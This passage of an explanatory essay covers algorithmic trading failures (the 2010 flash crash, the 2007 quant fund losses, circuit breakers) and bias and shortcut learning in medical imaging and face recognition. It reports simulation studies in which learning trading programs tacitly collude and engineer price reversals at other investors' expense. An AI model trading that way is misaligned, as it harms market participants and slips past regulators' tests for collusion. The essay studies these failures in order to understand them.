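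Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell and sell as it rose, which steadies a market. High Frequency Traders tended to do the opposite. On the three ordinary days, the price usually rose just after a second in which they were net buyers, and it stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. This fits the theory that the fastest programs accept slower traders' offers before those traders can update them. During the crash, the relationship between holdings and prices changed for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders.

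The intermediaries' combined holdings were also small compared with the sale. They never exceeded 6,000 contracts, and the fund's program was selling that many every two or three minutes.

The researchers changed their description of the role of high-frequency traders. In a draft that circulated soon after the crash, they concluded that these traders had not triggered it but had made the volatility worse by the way they responded to the selling. The abstract of the final version, published in 2017, reports only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Both statements can be true, because selling just ahead of a fall does little harm when there are plenty of buyers but may deepen the fall when there are few. The later wording stays closer to the data, since nobody can rerun the afternoon without the high-frequency traders to measure their effect. Paul Zubulake,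 an analyst quoted by WatersTechnology, took the joint report to mean that high-frequency traders were not responsible. That is fair if he meant that they did not trigger the crash, but according to the regulators, these traders added to the volume that sped up the sale.

Other researchers emphasise different factors. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the market data firm Nanex disputed the selling program's central role, arguing that it never sent orders for immediate execution at prices buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that type, but also argue that the usual link between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley and colleagues detected signs of trouble in the order flow hours before the crash. In 2015 US authorities added another possible cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded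 from his parents' house in London, with placing huge sell orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance that day, though he switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

Some of these accounts are compatible, because one large sale would more easily have caused a crash in a market already short of buyers. There is strong evidence that the sale happened and that it followed trading volume without regard to price. It is uncertain how much of the crash would have happened without it.

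### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by formula suffered the worst losses in their history, although their programs had no known fault and the stock market as a whole was fairly calm. These funds bought shares that their formulas rated as cheap and sold short an equal value of shares rated as expensive. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) When the whole market rises or falls, gains on one group of shares roughly offset losses on the other.

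The funds kept their formulas secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a much simpler strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The amount held in share i was

w_i = −(1/N) · (R_i − R_m)

where N is the number of shares, R_i is the previous day's return on the share, and R_m is the average return on all of them. The minus sign makes the strategy bet on a reversal. It had been profitable on average in every year since 1995, but in that week it produced these returns:

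| Date | Return of the simulated strategy |
|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% |
| 8 August | −2.83% |
| 9 August | −2.86% |
| 10 August | +5.92% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Funds with similar formulas owned many of the same shares. The sale pushed down the prices of shares these funds had bought and, as the seller closed its short positions, pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. Their losses then forced them to cut positions too. The sharp rebound on the Friday supports this account, because prices that had fallen on real news about the companies would probably have stayed down. The account is still an inference from a simulated strategy and public prices, because the funds' trades are not public.

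Borrowing made the cycle much worse. The simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds had borrowed more to keep up their profits. Suppose a fund holds $8 of positions for every $1 of its investors' money. A 2% loss on the positions costs 16 cents and leaves 84 cents of the investors' dollar. To return to the 8-to-1 ratio, the fund has to cut its positions by roughly 15%, to $6.72, and those trades push prices further against every fund with similar holdings.

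Hall describes the same mechanism in the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. The fund's founders included Nobel laureates, and banks and other funds had copied its trading style. He argues that as more money follows one strategy, firms must borrow more to earn the same return, which leaves them more exposed when conditions change. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), many hedge funds use borrowed money to hold similar positions in government bonds, and market intelligence suggests that cutting these positions added to a rise in French government borrowing costs in 2026. The effect on other markets was limited.

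A human investor with the same shares and debts would also have lost money in 2007, so it is hard to call the funds brittle in the sense that KataGo is. Khandani and Lo suggest that the use of formulas was incidental. The funds' risk models did fail, however. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily returns followed a normal distribution, even one such move would not be expected in the history of the universe. The models had measured risk in a period when the other funds were not all selling.

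### Circuit breakers and trading halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The one that paused the E-mini dealt with stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price.

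Prices began to recover immediately after the pause, which suggests that it helped. Five seconds is a very long time for a trading program, and long enough for new buy orders to accumulate. But this was a single event, and prices might have been about to recover anyway.

The US market-wide trading halt did not take effect that day because it required a 10% fall, and the market fell slightly less. In June 2010 US regulators began testing five-minute trading pauses for individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all trading in US shares for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day. Trading stopped under this rule four times in March 2020.

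Trading halts can also cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of the first four trading days. Many observers thought investors were hurrying to sell before the next halt could stop them, and the regulator suspended the rule within the week.

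Rules based on price would not have been a good remedy for Knight's malfunction, because they take effect only in shares whose prices move sharply, and Knight was also losing money in shares that moved much less. A limit inside the firm, such as the comparison the SEC suggested, would have stopped all the stray orders within moments.

### Programs that learn how to trade

A learning trader is a program that works out its own strategy from experience. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that several such programs trading in a simulated market earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent.

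The programs used Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action a in every state s of the market. After each trade it updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit from the trade, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The constant γ sets how much the future counts, and α sets how much weight the new experience gets. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes it tries another at random, less often as training goes on.

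*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the simulated market, in which a few informed speculators, all Q-learning programs, receive news about what an asset is worth. They trade with a market maker, with long-term investors who ignore the news, and with noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. If every speculator trades heavily on the news, the price adjusts quickly and all of them earn little. They would earn more if they all traded less, as a cartel would. The programs' profits were above the competitive level when there was either little noise in the market or a lot, but not in between.

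When there is little noise, the price shows roughly how much everyone is trading. The programs learned a strategy that nobody had programmed. They held back because when one of them traded heavily, the price crossed a threshold and the others traded heavily too, which wiped out the gain.

When there is a lot of noise, the cause is cruder. Suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8, and the program has estimated both correctly. Noise then turns one heavy trade into a loss of 30. If α is 0.1 and we leave out the future term, the estimate for heavy trading drops to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. The program now prefers cautious trading and rarely tries heavy trading again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of 50 would have raised the estimate to 14, but that error would not have lasted, because the program would have kept trading heavily and later results would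 have pulled the estimate back towards 10. When all the programs underestimate heavy trading, they all trade cautiously and earn more as a group. Goldstein calls this result "artificial stupidity".

In both cases prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. This is a problem for regulators, who have generally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion.

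*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, gave the programs the ability to plan, so they could anticipate how their trades would later change the market. Knowledge at Wharton covered the paper in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*. The simulation also included momentum traders, who buy after prices have risen. The programs again coordinated without communicating. When good news arrived, they bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The momentum traders followed, and the programs sold to them. Goldstein's slides (2026) describe the end of the cycle as a crash-like reversal.

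Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to reality better than experiments on people, because a program does not behave differently in a laboratory. That is true of the program, but real markets have many more participants, their rules and conditions change, and firms may use quite different learning methods. Goldstein also points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Without such data, nobody can check the results against real trading or rule out that something similar is already happening on a small scale.

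### The warnings of 2026

Officials at the Bank of England became more worried over the year to November 2026. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 30 June 2026, the deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that this could change quickly. In *Agents of change* (2026), she argued that AI agents could amplify volatility when markets are under stress if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a possible shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing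 rules were enough.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). In November, Hall said that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

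These warnings are about what might happen, and Breeden cited no crash that learning traders had caused. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, supports her description. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of responding firms used AI agents to support human decisions and 46% used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. It adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide what to buy or sell. The survey covered only about 100 firms and relied on their own accounts of their AI use.

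The Bank is trying to get better evidence through Project Logos, in which AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. One aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In his 2024 speech, Hall accepted that a diverse set of agents might behave no more alike than human traders do, but he expected firms to settle on similar models because these would earn the most.

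Trading systems that learn would also be harder to diagnose than Knight's router. Hall asked what would happen if a tiny change in prices flipped a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A human supervisor could not easily tell whether the network had made an error or had found a real pattern in prices. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable, even in principle, to express an AI agent's decision rule in concepts they have. The evidence from Go does not support so strong a claim. Researchers cannot directly read KataGo's rule for evaluating a ring, but by changing one stone at a time they have learned a good deal about when it goes wrong.

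### How far the comparison with Go holds

Like KataGo, the trading systems had good records under the conditions their designers had assumed, but those records were almost no help in predicting what would happen outside them. Power Peg was defective for seven years and cost Knight nothing until an order switched it on. Selling in proportion to volume is safe on most days, and Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy made money on average for more than a decade. A fund's past returns have the same weakness as an Elo rating, because both average over the situations that happened to come up.

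Knight's case has little else in common with Go. Its programmers knew what the router should do, and an earlier version had done it. Deleting the old code or restoring the counter would have removed the fault completely. KataGo has no faulty line to delete, and training it on one kind of ring left it vulnerable to others. The router's behaviour was programmed rather than learned, so its failure is evidence about software testing and supervision, not generalisation.

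The selling program of 2010 is a closer match. Its designers used trading volume as a sign of willing buyers, much as the Pong agent used its opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball. Both signals worked until they stopped tracking what they stood for. The program's designers chose its signal, whereas the Pong agent picked up its own in training, which suggests that a system can rely on a shortcut without having learned it.

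But the crash also depended on coupling, in which each program's output becomes part of the others' input. Replaying an ordinary day's market data through the selling program would not have revealed the danger, because recorded volume does not rise in response to the program's own sales. Nor would testing each firm's program separately. The closest thing to coupling in Go is self-play, where a program's opponents change along with it. But a finished KataGo network makes its mistakes on its own, so anyone can reproduce one by setting up a losing position and running the program.

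Opponents matter in markets too, as Sarao's conviction shows, but they rarely have the advantages of the researchers who attacked KataGo. Those researchers could play a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, using only computing time. A trader looking for a flaw in a rival's program has to test it with real trades, which cost money, usually cannot tell which program is on the other side, and may find that its owner has changed it by the next day.

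The learning traders are the systems most like KataGo, although the evidence about them so far comes from simulations. A Q-learning program that abandons heavy trading after one bad result resembles a Go program whose search hardly visits a move with a low initial probability. In both cases, a low estimate keeps the program from getting the experience that would correct it. KataGo loses the game as a result, while the trading programs make more money at other investors' expense. A program that had learned to hold back among its training partners might do badly against an aggressive newcomer, which would be much closer to KataGo's trouble with opponents unlike itself. Goldstein does not discuss that case, and he describes no human baseline for the experiments.

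## Bias: when the errors follow a pattern

The game and trading programs mostly failed when an opponent, a market or a rule change took them outside their usual conditions. Other systems make many of their mistakes in everyday use, mainly on one kind of case. A face recognition program may confuse elderly women with one another far more often than it does young men, even on clear photographs like those it handles every day. Such a program is biased because its errors are systematic and tied to a group, but it isn't necessarily brittle, since the errors appear under its usual conditions.

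### Four meanings of "bias"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, prefers the term "demographic differential" to "bias". Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that "bias" has different meanings in statistics, sociology, engineering and AI.

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average error:

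bias = E[estimate] − true value

A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high on average has a bias of 2 kg, however much the individual readings vary. The simulated traders that kept underestimating the profit from heavy trading had this kind of bias.

The inductive bias of a learning method is the set of assumptions that make it favour some solutions over others. A convolutional network, for example, is built on the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image. A system needs this sort of bias to generalise, because without any assumptions it could memorise its examples but would have no basis for choosing one answer over another on a new case.

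People also call a system biased when it relies on a shortcut, as the Pong agent did when it watched its opponent's paddle instead of the ball. And they call it biased when its error rates differ between groups, such as men and women. A shortcut can cause unequal error rates, but so can other things. If a camera underexposes dark skin, a program may miss more matches among dark-skinned people without using any shortcut.

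### A weak group inside a strong average

Suppose a program reads scans with 97% accuracy overall, but with only 70% accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Its accuracy a for everyone else follows from

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × a = 97%

which gives 98.4%. Out of 1,000 patients, the program misreads 15 of the 50 in the small group and 15 of the other 950. Half its errors fall on a twentieth of the patients, whose error rate is 19 times everyone else's.

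A rival program with 96% accuracy in every group would rank lower on a benchmark, although it would misread only 2 of those 50 patients. The developer of the first program would also have little reason to fix the problem if only overall accuracy mattered, because raising the small group's accuracy to 98.4% would add just 1.4 points to it.

A tester can see this flaw by counting each group's results separately, whereas a Go program's fatal mistake in one position out of 10,000 might not appear in a test. But the tester has to know which groups to count and have enough cases from each. With 50 patients, the estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

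### How a shortcut passes the test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. It classifies rules by which examples they work on. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples. A shortcut also works on new examples drawn at random from the same source, which is how most benchmarks test a system. The intended rule still works when the examples differ systematically from the training data.

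In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures showed which rule the researchers wanted, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned. A convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut of relying on position.

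Animals do the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze, despite having poor colour vision, because they could smell the paint.

A shortcut can make a system both biased and brittle. If most photographs of cows in the training data show grass, a network can learn to look for grass. It will then be biased, because it will tend to miss the few cows on beaches even in a test with the usual mix of photographs. It will also be brittle, because its accuracy will collapse if someone uses it in a country where most cows stand on sand. More data often doesn't help, because a larger collection of photographs usually has the same association between cows and grass.

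### Reading the hospital, the ruler and the ink

In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their network CheXNet, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia better than radiologists. Four radiologists read 420 test images, and the researchers scored CheXNet and each radiologist by agreement with the others. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The radiologists did not have the patmients' histories, which they would normally use. The comparison covered only one task, and the researchers did not break down the results by age, sex or race.

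A year later, John Zech and colleagues showed how such a network could score well without learning much about pneumonia. They trained one on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals, but ranking those patients only by hospital would have given about 0.86. On images from Indiana, the network reached only 0.82.

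The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible clue, a metal token that staff place on the patient, which looks different at each hospital. A pneumonia patient at the hospital with few cases would tend to get too low a score because of being there.

A similar problem appeared in skin cancer diagnosis. Also in 2017, a Stanford team trained a network on 129,450 photographs of skin conditions and found that it matched 21 dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths in biopsied cases. Members of the group later reported that their program was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them, so a ruler was a sign that an expert already suspected cancer.

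A 2019 experiment in Germany tested another such clue. Researchers took images of 130 moles and melanomas with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark the skin. A commercial program cleared 84% of the harmless moles without ink, but only 46% of the same moles with it, so the ink must have caused the extra errors. Cropping the ink out of the images restored the program's performance. No dermatologist would take ink for a sign of cancer, so these errors also show brittleness.

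### Who gets a false all-clear

The most thorough study of unequal errors in AI readings of chest X-rays is *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), published in revised form in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on images from a Boston hospital, each to detect either one of three conditions or "no finding", meaning nothing wrong. They tested the networks on images from the same hospital and on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

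They focused on underdiagnosis, which for a condition such as an enlarged heart is the share of patients with the condition whom the network misses. For "no finding", it is the share of ill patients whom the network classifies as healthy. The rates differed by age, sex and race on every task, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. Earlier research had found that such networks underdiagnose Black patients. The same method gave a gap of 43 points between age groups for eye disease, but less than 2 points for skin images, so large gaps are not inevitable.

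To see whether demographic shortcuts were responsible, the researchers froze each trained network and checked how well a simple classifier could read a patient's age, race or sex from its internal values. The more of this information a network held, the larger its gaps tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding". This suggests that the networks used demographic shortcuts, but a network can hold information without using it, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the link may also have a medical basis, because age and sex affect which diseases people get and how these look on an X-ray.

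The answer key can also be biased, because software usually extracts the "correct" diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists overlooked a disease more often in one group, the key would contain their mistakes, and a network that repeated those mistakes would appear accurate.

### Fairness at one hospital may not carry to the next

Yang and colleagues largely closed the gaps at the original hospital. One method, GroupDRO, gives extra weight in training to whichever group has the highest loss. Another, DANN, penalises the network if a second network can work out a patient's group from its internal values. In models that detect enlarged hearts, these methods removed a 20-point gap between age groups with little loss of overall accuracy.

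The networks that were fairest in Boston were not reliably the fairest elsewhere, although those that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In 5, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on images from outside Boston, and in 3 more the relationship was weak.

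A network trained on images from Stanford gave men and women there a false all-clear at almost the same rate. On images from Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The gap at a new hospital is the old gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate, and tests at the first hospital cannot measure that difference.

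A developer with no data from the new hospital can still improve the odds of fair performance there by choosing the network that encodes the least demographic information. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and demographic characteristic, this led to smaller gaps between groups, on average, than choosing the network that had been fairest on the original data, though it may not do so in every case.

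In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that fairness also depends on how a hospital turns the network's scores into decisions. They studied rare findings in X-rays from Vietnam and Boston. A network can rank patients acceptably by risk and still miss many ill people in one group once someone sets a threshold score for raising an alarm. Which patients the network missed depended on the combination of finding, group and threshold. GroupDRO alone did not stop it from missing patients with rare findings in some groups.

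### Better than people at matching faces

*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) is a benchmark in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (2014) reported 98.52% accuracy for its program, against 97.53% for people. The human figure came from online workers who saw only tightly cropped faces. When they saw the whole photograph, they scored about 99.2%. Beating untrained people who see only cropped faces does not meet the definition of superhuman.

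Experts are harder to match. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes a test with difficult pairs of photographs, on which students scored 82%, forensic face examiners 90% and seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, 97%. By 2017 the best programs performed about as well as professional examiners on difficult pairs, and they have improved a great deal since.

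The benchmark also provided little evidence of how well systems would work on most people. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, cite an estimate that 77.5% of its faces were male and 83.5% were white. They assembled a more balanced set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and had a dermatologist classify each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, which is a different task from recognising who someone is.

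| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft's error rate | Face++'s error rate | IBM's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have hidden much of this. Face++, for instance, misclassified 21.3% of women overall, but 6% of lighter-skinned women and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. The African parliaments' photographs were generally of lower quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa's parliament alone, where the photographs were consistently good and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned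 women. The researchers do not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, because it may be correlated with face shape, hairstyle or other features that were rare in the training data.

These figures are out of date. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft withdrew gender classification from new customers in 2022. The speed of the improvement suggests that much of the gap came from data and priorities that the companies could change, rather than from a limit of the technology.

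### False matches in NIST's tests

A face recognition program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can wrongly match photographs of two different people, or fail to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Most systems use one threshold for everyone because they can't adjust it to the person in the picture.

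In 2019 NIST published the first large study of how these errors vary by group, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government databases. Its presentation of December 2025 shows that large differences remain. With one threshold for everyone, a program from the company Innovatrics had these false match rates when it compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

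| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The last rate is more than 200 times the first. All the photographs were high-quality portraits, so poor photography does not explain the difference. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, such differences can arise when a group is underrepresented in the training data. Missed matches depend much more on the photograph. Poor lighting can make them more common among people with dark skin, and a badly adjusted camera can make them more common among people who are very tall or short.

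Even a tiny false match rate matters when a program searches a large database. If the rate per comparison is r and the database holds n people of the relevant group, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − r)^n

which is roughly n × r when that product is small. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. A search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false match about 18% of the time, and a search for a man about 0.8% of the time. Women fare worse even though they are the minority.

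In NIST's own search tests, one program returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, but that explains only a small part of the difference. With another program, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST concludes that the leading programs are very accurate, that most still make more errors for some groups than for others, and that some developers have reduced these differences since 2019. How uneven the errors are therefore depends partly on which program a buyer chooses.

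### Two programs for the British police

British police use the Police National Database to compare pictures of unknown suspects with custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the program then in use, version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs, divided evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and white people, so differences in group size could not explain the results.

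When the laboratory searched for people who were in the database, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. This accuracy of 99.91% excludes searches for people who were not in the database, where the results depended heavily on the threshold.

| Measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a false match, at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
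| Searches that found the right person, at a threshold of 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the program found fewer of the people it was looking for, and Asian people went from one of the higher error rates to the lowest. A claim that the program is "biased against" a group therefore needs to specify the threshold and the type of error. In this kind of search, a false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, because the police may investigate them.

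Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the authorities had known about the bias for more than a year. Police forces successfully lobbied against a higher threshold meant to reduce the bias, because it produced fewer potential suspects. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that later versions of its software had significantly less bias.

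The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has chosen a program from Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a wide range of thresholds at which the program made no errors for any group in the same test. Differences between groups appeared only well outside that range. At one very strict threshold, the program found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but the volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. Pictures from security cameras are often neither, which may narrow or eliminate the error-free range.

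### The dispute over remedies

Adding more varied data is the least controversial remedy. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared networks trained on X-rays of men, of women and of both, and the networks trained on both usually did best for each sex. Where real images are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a network trained first on 565,000 synthetic X-rays and then on 66,000 real ones. On the NIH images, the gap in underdiagnosis between the best and worst groups fell from 0.349 to 0.269. The confidence intervals overlap, so this improvement may not hold up, and most of the gap remains.

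More data will not remove a shortcut if the new data also contain it. Deleting sensitive information may not work either. Geirhos and colleagues cite a recruitment program at Amazon that had learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names would not have solved the problem, because the program could infer their sex from clues such as the name of a women's college.

Reweighting, as in GroupDRO, changes training directly. Critics object that this can close a gap by making the better-off group do worse. For example, a hospital could equalise its missed diagnoses by missing more disease in men, which would help nobody. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates can reduce performance for every group, though their own results at the original hospital were better, with overall accuracy barely changed.

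Separate thresholds are simple and can equalise one kind of error without any retraining. A hospital knows its patients' ages and could set a lower alarm threshold for the age group in which the program tends to miss cases. But two patients with identical scans could then get different answers, and the group with the lower threshold would have more false alarms. A camera at a stadium gate usually can't use separate thresholds, because its operators don't know who is in front of it. For such systems, NIST recommends setting the single threshold to suit the group with the most false matches. This protects that group but causes more missed matches overall, which the British forces did not want to accept.

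### Why the criteria conflict

Some of this dispute has no technical solution, because reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict each other. Suppose a program finds 80% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 100 people are ill, so the program raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. In group B, 300 people are ill, so it raises 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones. The error rates are identical, but an alarm is correct 47% of the time in group A and 77% in group B, so a doctor who treats every alarm alike will overtreat group A.

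*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version for programs that give each person a score between 0 and 1. The scores are calibrated if, in each group, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are ill, and likewise for every other score. The proof assumes that the scores are calibrated, that healthy people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that ill people have the same average score, y, in both groups.

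Let p be the share of a group that is ill, its base rate. Calibration means that the average score in the group must equal p, so

x · (1 − p) + y · p = p

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if the groups' base rates differ. The only exception is when x is 0 and y is 1, where the program predicts perfectly and the division is no longer possible. With unequal base rates and imperfect predictions, no program can meet all three conditions.

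The conflict also shows up in practice. Among Yang and colleagues' networks for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85. The theorem does not determine how severe the conflict must be, and the conflict weakens as predictions improve. Idemia's program made no errors on those photographs over a range of thresholds, so no trade-off arose there.

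Somebody therefore has to decide which error matters most in each use. Yang and colleagues prioritise avoiding missed disease because their programs would mostly screen patients, and a false all-clear delays treatment. In a police search, it makes more sense to prioritise avoiding false matches, because a false match can lead to an arrest. The base rates also need checking, because a group whose illnesses doctors often miss will appear healthier in the records than it is.

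### Are human experts less biased?

Very few studies have given experts and programs the same cases and reported the results by patient group. The best evidence comes from dermatology. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested several programs on 656 images of biopsied skin conditions. The programs did worse on dark skin, as did the dermatologists who reviewed the same images.

Matthew Groh and colleagues ran a much larger test of doctors in 2024, with 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors. Working from photographs alone, the dermatologists named the right condition 38% of the time and the general doctors 19%. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Advice from a program that was about equally accurate on both made both groups considerably more accurate, but it widened the general doctors' gap between light and dark skin. A fair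 program can still make care less equal, depending on how people use its advice.

People recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races, and face recognition programs have had a similar weakness. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research which found that systems from Western countries did better on Western faces, and those from Asian countries on Asian faces. Limited experience with other faces is a plausible cause in both cases. The comparison is different for X-rays, because networks can work out a patient's race from the image far better than radiologists can. A radiologist may have prejudices, but is unlikely to infer race from the image and use it as a shortcut.

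Human and machine biases also differ in scale. Two radiologists may have different weaknesses, so one can catch the other's mistakes. If a thousand hospitals use the same program, it will make the same mistakes about the same kinds of patients at all of them.

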